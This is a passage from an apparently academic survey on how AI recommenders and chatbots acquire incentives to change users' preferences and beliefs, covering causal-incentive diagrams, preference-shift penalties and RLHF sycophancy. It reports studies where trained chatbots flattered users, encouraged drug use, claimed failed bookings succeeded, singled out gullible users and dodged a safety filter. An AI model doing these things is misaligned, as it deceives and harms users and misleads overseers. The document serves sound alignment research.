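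Everitt and colleagues prove the general result by applying the private, uninformative and state-based assumptions to the user's answers instead of the reward function. Under these assumptions, the system's only instrumental goal for the answers is to make them more informative. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to her as soon as possible.

The result depends on the designers' model of how people express their preferences. Suppose it treats every answer as 80% reliable and ignores pressure. The assistant then expects 0.8 whether it asks or presses, so it has no reason to avoid pressing. If the designers have found in calm interviews that emphatic answers are 95% reliable, and people under pressure answer emphatically, the assistant will prefer pressing people to asking casually.

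People may also act to teach the assistant. A user might play a jazz album that bores her because she wants the assistant to suggest more jazz. An assistant that treated this as an ordinary choice would conclude that she liked the album. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes research showing that, in the best joint strategy, the person chooses some actions to convey information and the assistant interprets them accordingly.

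### When the preferences do not stay fixed

Direct learning also has a problem if the user's tastes change. When answers are 80% reliable, each answer of "pop" multiplies the odds that she prefers pop to jazz by four. After ten such answers, the odds are about a million to one. If she then comes to prefer jazz, the assistant will treat her new answers as probable mistakes until she has said "jazz" ten times and the two genres are equally likely again.

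Designers could give old answers less weight, but they would need to know how much of the variation in people's answers is real change in their preferences. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied 404 people over three to five sessions within two weeks. In each session, participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and six of the cases came up repeatedly. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs.

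Some participants came to rely on fewer factors as the sessions went on, while others seemed to answer more randomly. A system should probably follow a change that comes from reconsidering and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but Keswani and colleagues found that choices alone don't show how or why people changed their minds. Models trained on participants' choices had error rates 5 to 16% higher for those whose answers and decision rules were both unstable than for stable participants.

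A personalized system still assumes that preferences are fixed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a personalized assistant targets the preferences it currently infers, so it does not allow for later changes in the user or in society.

### Eight ways to score a person who changes

Carroll and colleagues dropped the assumption in 2024 with the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, in which the person has a cognitive state $\theta_t$ that the system can influence. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, which can score any step, including steps when the person is in a different state. Someone can therefore object now to being shown something later, even if she would enjoy it by then. Carroll and colleagues call a process *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

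Their example of Bob and the conspiracy theories is ambiguous in this sense. At each step, the system either shows Bob a conspiracy theory, which puts him in the "influenced" state, or does nothing, which returns him to his "natural" state. The two versions of Bob score these actions as follows:

| Bob's state | Do nothing | Show a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

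Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts three times. If we score each step by how Bob rates it at the time, always showing him conspiracy theories gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while never showing them gives 30. With two steps the totals would be 0 and 20, so influencing Bob gives the higher total only if the system acts at least three times.

Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with seven others. The table shows scores under all eight for the three-step example, but the myopic scores cover only the first step.

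| Objective | Whose preferences count | Never show | Always show | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | 30 | 100 | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 | Ignores what he wanted before the influence |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 | Can lock in his early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the system | 30 | −300 | Gives up on improving his preferences beyond that course |
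| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, which must develop as they would have without the system | 30 | Not allowed | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, one step at a time | 10 | −100 | Still rewards influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One state the designers choose, here the natural one | 30 | −300 | Requires someone to choose |
| Pareto-unambiguous desirability | Every state he could be in | Allowed | Not allowed | May permit only doing nothing |

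The last objective accepts a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Natural Bob rates constant conspiracy theories at −300, which is lower than doing nothing, so that policy fails. Among the policies that pass, the objective picks one where no alternative would raise one version's rating without lowering another's, so it never adds the ratings into a total.

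Most of the objectives avoid harming Bob here, but several fail for Derek, who longs to be a poet and would hate being one. Under the initial, natural shifts and myopic objectives, the AI system would motivate him to become a poet. The natural shifts objective resembles the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues.

Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't reliably help. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait increases engagement immediately but makes users distrust the feed, so only a short-sighted system chooses it. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. But a system that plans further ahead may get more reward by making users addicted. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple deterministic cases in which the system can permanently change a person from one state to another. If the change leads to a higher long-run average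 reward than any policy could achieve without it, the real-time objective rewards the change once the system plans far enough ahead.

These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it does. Some of the results depend on treating one point of natural Bob's displeasure as equal to one point of influenced Bob's pleasure, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge is contested. If influenced Bob's ratings counted for a tenth as much, each later conspiracy theory would add only 10 points, the same as doing nothing. Under the real-time objective, later conspiracy theories would then never make up for the initial loss of 100, however far ahead the system planned.

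### Estimating how users would have changed

Two of the eight objectives require an estimate of how a person would have changed without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a way to estimate this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Ideally, they would measure how a user's preferences develop when she can see all the available content and choose what to attend to. Nobody has data on such users, so they use a recommender that picks items at random and call the resulting changes *natural preference shifts*.

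A neural network learns from records of what recommenders showed people and what those people chose. It infers each user's preferences and predicts how those preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has deployed yet. Like direct learning, this method requires assuming a rule for how preferences lead to choices.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. Users start near 130° and tend to adopt preferences they expect the feed to satisfy. They choose less randomly near 80° and 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there. The researchers trained the network on 7,500 of the 10,000 sequences in their data, each containing ten choices.

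They then gave each recommender's items three scores, based on the preferences its users actually developed, their initial preferences and their natural preferences. The "penalized" recommenders learned to maximize the sum of the three scores, while the others maximized only the first. "Long-term" recommenders used reinforcement learning to plan ahead.

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
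|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users to preferences they would not otherwise have had. The items it recommended had almost no value by users' initial preferences and negative value by their natural ones. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement by about 30%, to less than the ordinary myopic recommender achieved.

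These scores came from the true rules of the simulation, which a real company would not know. When Carroll and colleagues trained and scored the long-term recommenders with the learned model of users instead, the penalized one still came out ahead. But the ordinary recommender's sum was 7.17 under the learned model, and its true sum was 3.36. Designers could therefore have told which recommender was better, but would have greatly underestimated how far the worse one fell short.

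The simulation also favoured the method, because Carroll and colleagues set it up so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to change users. They expect real people's preferences to depend on many more beliefs than the simulated users had, and modelling those preferences to require more varied data.

### Is any baseline neutral?

The simulated users' preferences changed even under random recommendations. They stayed fairly spread out but drifted towards the region opposite the one where the ordinary recommenders sent them. Even a random feed draws on some catalogue, so if most of the catalogue is about football, the "natural" user will see mostly football.

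Farquhar and colleagues wanted to remove the incentive to change preferences so that nobody would have to say which preferences are good. One objection is that choosing a baseline already involves such a judgement, because people are influenced even without the system. *Constructive Alignment* argues that any system that structures how people interact makes some actions easier and others harder, and so affects what they come to want. It cites a randomized study from before the 2018 US election, in which people who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less polarized and reported greater well-being. A feed that keeps its users as polarized as usual therefore has no effect if the baseline is ordinary Facebook use, but a harmful effect if the baseline is not using Facebook.

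Carroll and colleagues also had to choose what counts as doing nothing. In their clickbait example, it means showing ordinary news, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

If people had preferences of their own to return to, those would provide a less arbitrary baseline. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model users who protect themselves by consuming fewer recommendations. The model draws on hedonic adaptation, the psychological idea that opinions drift back to a baseline after a temporary change, so users who cut down should recover their "innate" preferences. *Constructive Alignment* rejects the idea that preferences are stored inside people in this way and cites research in which they form through action, tools and other people. On that view, using one feed less only exposes a user to other influences.

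The objection is stronger against some uses of a baseline than others. A path-specific objective uses the baseline only to avoid rewarding the system for changing the person. Any baseline that the system's action can't affect will do this, even one that describes a miserable life. But a penalty for moving people away from a baseline makes the baseline a target, so if the baseline is a life of heavy smoking, the system is penalized when its user quits.

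### A programme for giving up smoking

Suppose an assistant scores a point for each day its user goes without smoking over two weeks. If it coaches her, she finds it hard and manages only one smoke-free day in the first week, but her cravings weaken and she manages five in the second. If it distracts her with games, she manages three in the first week, but her cravings stay as strong as before, so she manages only one in the second. The table shows how the two plans score if her cravings are the delicate state.

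| Cravings in the second week | Coaching | Distraction |
|---|---|---|
| As they would actually be | 1 + 5 = 6 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| As they would be without any programme | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| As they would be with a good human counsellor | 1 + 5 = 6 | 3 + 5 = 8 |

An ordinary objective favours coaching, while a path-specific objective favours distraction because it gives the assistant no credit for weakening the user's cravings, even though that is what she signed up for. A better baseline, such as a good counsellor, doesn't help. The objective is then calculated as if her cravings weaken whatever the assistant does, so the assistant still has no incentive to weaken them, even though no real counsellor is doing so.

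A penalty can favour either plan, depending on its baseline. If the baseline is no programme, a penalty of more than 2 points for weakening her cravings makes distraction the better plan. If the baseline is the counsellor, the penalty applies to distraction instead, which gives the assistant an incentive to change her cravings in a direction the designers have decided is good. The designers could also stop treating cravings as delicate, but they would still have to decide that the change is good.

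Removing the incentive therefore means that nobody has to rank the user's preferences, as its supporters say. But the system also gets no credit for changes to her preferences that she wants. An AI tutor with a path-specific objective would have the same problem if its designers counted the pupil's beliefs as delicate.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any general formula can make the distinction. In another of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of them and wants them even for times when she will be tired again. The numbers are the same as in Bob's example. Under the real-time and final objectives, the AI should nudge Diana and should also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Under the natural shifts, constrained and Pareto objectives,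 it should leave both alone. Any objective that depends only on the structure and the numbers must treat the two cases the same way.

Asking for help in advance, as the smoker did, doesn't always make a case easier. Alice also asked her assistant in advance to refuse unhealthy food, but later told it to ignore the request, so someone still has to decide which instruction counts. Carroll and colleagues note that it may be paternalistic to nudge Diana when she wants to be left alone.

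### Limits on how a system may change people

Some researchers accept that the system will change its user and try to set rules for how it does so. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score changes from one cognitive state to another, so that a person could specify which kinds of influence she wants. *Constructive Alignment* sketches five constraints on a system that otherwise tries to improve someone's well-being.

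One of them, *bounded influence*, limits how far and how fast her preferences may move. It compares her expected preferences at each time under the system's policy $\pi$ and a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance. The distance must stay below one limit at every step, and its sum over time must stay below another. The appropriate baseline depends on the setting. For an educational system it might be a human tutor, and *Constructive Alignment* concedes that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for problems such as addiction. Because the formula compares averages, a system that was equally likely to push a user to the far left or the far right could pass, since her expected position could stay the same.

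Another constraint, *reflective endorsement*, requires that the person not regret what happened when she looks back at the end. This would rule out making Derek a poet, but it would allow what Alice's assistant did, because she ends up endorsing it. A third constraint, *epistemic integrity*, forbids the system from increasing the factual errors that affect the person's preferences. It could rule out Alice's assistant if the assistant soothed her with falsehoods, but it would not rule out one that reassured her without misleading her.

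The remaining two constraints are *inner coherence*, which limits conflict between a person's immediate wants and her longer-term goals and values, and *empowerment under uncertainty*, which requires the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) makes a version of the second constraint the whole objective. Its assistant tries to increase how much a person's actions affect what happens, without ever estimating what she prefers. The method scaled to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

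An assistant that only increases a smoker's control over her surroundings might just as readily make cigarettes easier to get as easier to avoid. *Constructive Alignment* therefore argues that empowerment has to cover the person's beliefs and preferences as well as the outside world, so that the system doesn't narrow what she could come to want. It gives no formula for this, and leaves designers to choose the baseline, the distance measure and the limits in its other constraints.

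## Language models trained on users' ratings

Developers already train some chatbots on reactions from the people who use them, so researchers can compare the control incentive with what real systems do. A thumbs-up on a reply plays the same part as a click on a recommended post. In the diagram, the user's state appears twice, before and after she reads the reply:

```
 (user before reply) -----> (user after reply) -----.
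          |                          ^              |
          |                          |              |
          v                          |              v
      (message) ................> [reply] ----> (rating) ----> <reward>
```

The user's state includes her mood and beliefs. The direct arrow from the reply to the rating covers qualities she would reward in any state, such as clear writing. Another path runs from the reply through her later state to the rating, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on that state. This path exists even in a one-turn conversation, because she must read the reply before rating it.

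Suppose she asks whether her business plan is sound, and the plan has a flaw she has not noticed. If the chatbot praises the plan, she believes it is sound and rates the reply 9 out of 10. If the chatbot points out the flaw, she learns of it and rates the reply 6. If she knew about the flaw and the chatbot praised the plan anyway, she would rate the reply 3. Praise earns the highest rating only because it leads her to believe the plan is sound, so the chatbot has an instrumental control incentive on her belief.

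### Paid raters and frozen reward models

If a developer pays other people to rate the replies, the reward depends on the rater's belief instead of the user's. A rater who checks the plan will mark the praise down, but one who skims it may be as easy to fool as the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will rate it, so it can only learn strategies that work on raters in general. This advantage of paid raters disappears if they also hold the conversations, since their messages give clues about them.

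Developers often train a reward model to predict ratings and then have the chatbot maximize the predictions. If the reward model is frozen and scores single replies, nobody's later state lies on a path from the reply to the reward. The control incentive is gone, but the behaviour may not change:

| Source of the reward | Praise | Criticism | Whose later beliefs lie on a path to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
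| The user | 9 | 6 | The user's |
| A paid rater who checks the plan | 3 | 6 | The rater's |
| A frozen model of users' ratings | 9 | 6 | Nobody's |

In the last row, the chatbot still praises the plan, and the user's false belief is a side effect. The frozen click model for recommenders avoided this problem by predicting what a user with her original tastes would click on. A reward model, however, learns from the ratings of people who had already read the replies, so its predictions include the effect of the replies on them.

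In longer conversations, there can also again be a causal path from the chatbot's answer through the user's state to the reward model's score. The user's next message depends on her state, and the reward model scores the chatbot's answer to that message.

### How a reward model passes on its raters' preferences

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when a chatbot maximizes a fixed reward learned from human comparisons. They assume that training ends at the policy that best trades reward against staying close to the original model:

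$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x, y)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the training. Suppose the original model endorses a user's mistake in 20% of its replies, and those replies score one point more than corrections. Training raises the share to 40% at $\beta = 1$ and to 65% at $\beta = 2$. If corrections scored one point more instead, the share would fall to 8% at $\beta = 1$. A model that never endorsed the mistake would not start doing so, because this training only changes how often existing behaviour occurs.

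Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 128 replies, half agreeing with the user and half correcting the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing replies the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average score, and rarer on the others.

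Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more than independent raters do, since they may share the mistake in the question. Existing data give this only partial support. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded replies from three collections of human preferences. They subtracted how often the preferred reply was the less agreeable one from how often it was the more agreeable one:

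| Collection | Who chose | All claims | False claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Live users of a public site | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Live users had the strongest preference for agreement in the last column, where agreement does the most harm, but not overall. The collections also differ in their questions and instructions, so the contrast may not be due to who did the rating. Much of the preference for agreement concerned true claims.

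### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what a chatbot learns when users' ratings are its only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations and the simulated users scored its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then updated the chatbot to produce more conversations like the top group and fewer like the bottom group.

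They built four kinds of conversation:

- *Therapy talk*: a user wants to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing, and likes replies that encourage it.
- *Booking assistance*: a user asks for a flight or a table, but the booking tool fails. The user cannot see the failure and dislikes hearing about it.
- *Action advice*: a user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. If the user goes ahead, the experience is pleasant and raises later ratings.
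- *Political questions*: a user's question reveals a political view, and the user likes agreement.

Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of bad choices and agreed with extreme political views. It sometimes tried to talk users out of a booking it could not make, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The same training made harmful behaviour much more common in Google's Gemma-2 models, which were up to three times as large.

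Only some of this behaviour depends on changing the user. The lie about the booking earns a high rating because the user comes to believe it, but agreeing with a user's political view can earn a high rating even if the user doesn't change. Williams and colleagues call all of this behaviour *feedback gaming* and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to preferences. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can learn to exploit how people give ratings, but weaker evidence that it would learn to change what they want.

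### Singling out the users who can be influenced

Most people would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into "gameable" ones, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others who did not. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give the rest appropriate advice.

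Suppose, using made-up ratings, that the gameable 2% of users give encouragement a 9 and good advice a 4, while other users give encouragement a 2 and good advice an 8. Giving everyone good advice averages 7.92, and encouraging everyone averages 2.14. Encouraging only the gameable users and giving the rest good advice averages 8.02. The gain over giving everyone good advice is small, but a system that maximizes the average rating will still treat the two groups differently.

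The chatbot learned to tell gameable users from the others even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In one variant, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned the difference faster than it had with the original profiles. In another, both groups started with identical messages, so the chatbot had to infer the type of user from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Half the users in these variants were gameable, which made the pattern easier to find.

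Chatbots that remember their users have many such cues. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points when a matching user profile came just before the question. Conversations from a different user's history also raised it, so the models were not only adapting to the current user.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that all the users in the training experiment were simulated and that some of the situations were unrealistic. For example, a booking tool failed every time. They argue that the results still matter if a small minority of real users give ratings that a model can exploit. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

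### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the mix.

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before each update. They tried giving it a general instruction, a written constitution and a five-point harm scale. In a fourth version, they used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was reliably best. In booking assistance, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour, even though it had access to the booking tool's error messages and instructions to treat hiding them as deception.

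Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also missed much of the problem, as the trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ. Adding safety data improved the therapy chatbot's scores but left its harmful behaviour largely in place, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

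Decoupled approval and MONA both leave in place the path from a reply, through the user, to her rating. Decoupled approval is meant to counter gains made through that path, but MONA would not help with therapy talk, because the chatbot gets its rating there after a single reply.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

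OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also says that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

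The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. It withdrew the whole update, including the changes unrelated to ratings.

The episode fits the diagram in that OpenAI gave users' ratings more influence over the reward, and the model moved towards replies that please users. Several things changed at once, though, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no comparison with a version that lacked only the new ratings signal.

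It is also unclear whether the model had an incentive to change anyone's mood during training. OpenAI describes a process in which the model writes replies to prompts and the reward signals score them. This suggests the new signal came from a model of past ratings, not from live users. If so, the model would have learned to agree with users because earlier users liked agreement, as in the last row of the business-plan table.

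Live users did affect the decision to launch. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. Choosing versions by how test users react restores the causal path through users' states, as in Krueger and colleagues' simulation.

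OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that users soon tire of but, as with recommenders, a longer horizon can also strengthen the incentive to change the user. OpenAI's later promise to test for sycophancy before each launch is more direct, since replies can be tested without relying on whether users liked them.

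### Chatbots built for engagement

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer process of this kind at Meta, covering 15 successive versions of the company's character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was engagement. The researchers considered users' reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward, so they had trained annotators choose the more engaging of two replies and used those choices to train a reward model. They used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to help select training examples.

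At the end of each cycle, Meta tested new versions on random groups of users for a week. Seven of the eight versions it deployed after launch raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in what Nie and colleagues call breadth and 19.4% in depth. Meta then collected new conversations and repeated the process. Paid annotators therefore supplied most of the reward within each version, while users' behaviour guided development from one version to the next. Engagement could have risen because conversations improved or because users became more dependent, and the figures don't show which.

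With the twelfth version, the process went wrong even by its own standard. The reward model scored the chatbot's replies higher in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual range, but engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and its use of emojis had risen sharply. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% in such comparisons as a warning.

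Other developers reward users' reactions more directly. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a system by Han and colleagues whose reward model predicts positive reactions in live traffic. The system improved results with real users but also created pressure to exploit the reward, which the developers had to balance against helpfulness and safety. The paper proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour over different periods instead of a single reaction, so that developers can see which behaviour a chatbot is exploiting and penalize it.

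### Incentives that exist only in the prompt

A developer can also describe an incentive in a chatbot's instructions, for instance by telling it that user satisfaction is its main measure of performance. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested whether incentives change how much models manipulate. They ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six tasks and varied the strength of the incentive, the instructions about honesty and the difficulty of succeeding without manipulation. The table gives the average size of the response to the incentive.

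| Task | Form of the incentive | Average response |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | A penalty for misstating a value | 0.250 |
| Committee | A competition with a winner and a loser | 0.181 |
| Inbox triage | Words restating a goal | 0.079 |
| Village commons | Words restating a goal | 0.054 |
| Debate | Words restating a goal | 0.014 |
| Sales | Words restating a goal | 0.010 |

In the bargaining task, two agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each says the tokens are worth to it, so an agent can get more by exaggerating. When the penalty for lying was large enough to make it a sure loss, the five reasoning models almost stopped lying. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model in the test that does not reason before it answers, hardly changed.

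Zaman and colleagues conclude that stating an incentive in words has no effect unless the payoffs change too, but their results support a weaker claim. In inbox triage, where the instructions discouraged the agent from passing on messages about a certain topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 had responses of 0.203 and 0.187. Both exceed the average for the committee task, where the payoffs did change, but each task measures manipulation differently, and Zaman and colleagues warn against comparing sizes directly across tasks. In village commons and inbox triage, whether the prompt forbade or permitted manipulation had more effect than the incentive or the difficulty.

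The models were not trained on these payoffs, so the study shows how finished models respond to the situation but not what they would learn from being rewarded in it. A performance measure in the prompt does not automatically belong in a diagram's utility node, because the model may not be maximizing it.

### When the model's aims differ from its training incentive

The reward and the environment can create an incentive to influence people during training, but whether the finished model tries to do so depends on how training changed it.

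Training may never lead a model to manipulate users, even if manipulation would raise its ratings, because training can only reinforce replies that the model sometimes produces. Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten turns, which should offer more ways to manipulate a user, but saw no significant increase in harm compared with conversations of one or two turns. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

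The model may also learn something other than how to get high ratings. The chatbot that encouraged users who liked red may have learned to look for people who would reward encouragement, or simply to encourage people who like red. Both rules get the same ratings in training, and they lead to different behavior only when the chatbot meets someone who likes red but dislikes the encouragement. Only the first rule would make the rating part of the chatbot's reason for acting, which the criteria of intent require.

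Bad behaviour that a model learns in one setting can also appear in others. A chatbot that Williams and colleagues had trained only on advice about risky actions also lied about failed bookings. But Zaman and colleagues found that models' rankings for manipulation in one task had, on average, almost no correlation with their rankings in another, so bad behaviour in one setting does not reliably predict it elsewhere.

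When Williams and colleagues let a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good. In one case, its reasoning included a plan to validate a user's belief that he needed methamphetamine for his job, partly "to keep him coming back to therapy". This looks like intent, but it does not settle what the model learned, because written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the reply.

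As Carroll and colleagues warned, a language model can pick up manipulative habits from the text it imitates, without any reward for them. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' analysis, in which preference training can either increase or reduce sycophancy. The preference training used fixed sets of compared replies, so the result doesn't show how training on live ratings would affect sycophancy.

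*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two behaviours in 13 versions of open models. Every model trained only to predict text deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. Dropping a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent in these models, but appeared in every version that had been trained further.

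Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that text-prediction models often gave up correct answers when challenged. The results may differ because Yao and colleagues used a bare objection, while Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals with arguments and citations. A model that imitates human text might well change its answer in response to an argument but not to a plain "are you sure?"

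Models can also learn sycophancy from rewards that involve no human rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an automated judge whose instructions emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judge was instructed to downplay those values. Removing users' ratings from the reward would therefore remove one incentive to influence users, but the chatbot could still learn to tell them what they want to hear.

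## What the guarantees lose when the diagram gets the person wrong

Even if training produces exactly the behaviour that a diagram predicts, the diagram may be wrong about the person. The guarantees that rest on the path criterion are all conditional. If the diagram and the listed assumptions are correct, a system that is optimal for the stated objective has no instrumental control incentive on the chosen variable. The proof establishes that this conclusion follows from the diagram and assumptions, but someone has to establish separately that they are correct.

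Leaving an arrow out of the diagram can hide a real incentive. Adding an unnecessary one can't, because an arrow marks only a possible effect, though it can make the diagram admit an incentive that doesn't exist. When Everitt and colleagues find no path from a recommender's posts through the user's opinions to the score, their finding holds for real users only if the effect left out of the diagram is also absent in reality.

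The guarantee depends entirely on the arrows left out of the diagram. If a cautious designer drew every arrow that the order of events allows, every variable between the decision and the reward would lie on a path from one to the other, and the diagram would rule out nothing about the person.

Designers sometimes leave an arrow out of the system's calculation on purpose. Carroll and colleagues describe this as giving the system an incorrect causal model, in which its outputs don't influence certain parts of the user's state. A path-specific objective leaves out the system's influence on the user's tastes. This protects the user as long as the designers know which parts of her state the system can affect.

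### A habit that nobody drew

Suppose the narrowing item in the two-click example changes the user's tastes and also builds a habit of tapping on whatever comes next, which adds 0.15 to the probability of the second click. The designers don't know about the habit, so their diagram has no node for it, and their path-specific objective freezes only her tastes.

| What the score counts | Varied item | Narrowing item |
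|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks, if there were no habit | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Clicks with tastes frozen, if there were no habit | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Actual clicks, with the habit | 1.2 | 1.45 |
| Clicks with tastes frozen, with the habit | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| Clicks with tastes and habit frozen | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The narrowing item now scores 1.25 against 1.2, so the recommender shows it again and the user's tastes narrow as before. The proof is still valid because the recommender gains nothing from the change in her tastes. It gains from the habit, which the theorem doesn't cover because the habit isn't in the diagram.

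The omission matters only if the habit affects the score. A flexible simulator, such as a large neural network fitted to users' records, would probably let the first item affect the second click in whatever way fits the data, so it would include the extra 0.15. A cruder simulator might let only tastes carry over from one item to the next. Though less accurate, it would happen to be safer here, because it would attribute the whole increase to tastes, remove it, and give the narrowing item 1.1.

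Even a diagram with the right nodes and arrows can leave out a dependence. A frozen user model favours the narrowing item again if designers train it on records of whole sessions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that the diagram Everitt and colleagues drew for this design is the same however the designers train the model.

To show the difference, Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism node* for each variable, representing the rule by which that variable responds to its causes. They then ask whether the rule for predicting clicks would change if people reacted differently to posts. If the model learned from past users, the rule would change, so an arrow runs from the mechanism for opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks, and another runs from there to the recommender's policy. The recommender adapts to how its posts influence people, although the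 ordinary diagram shows no such path.

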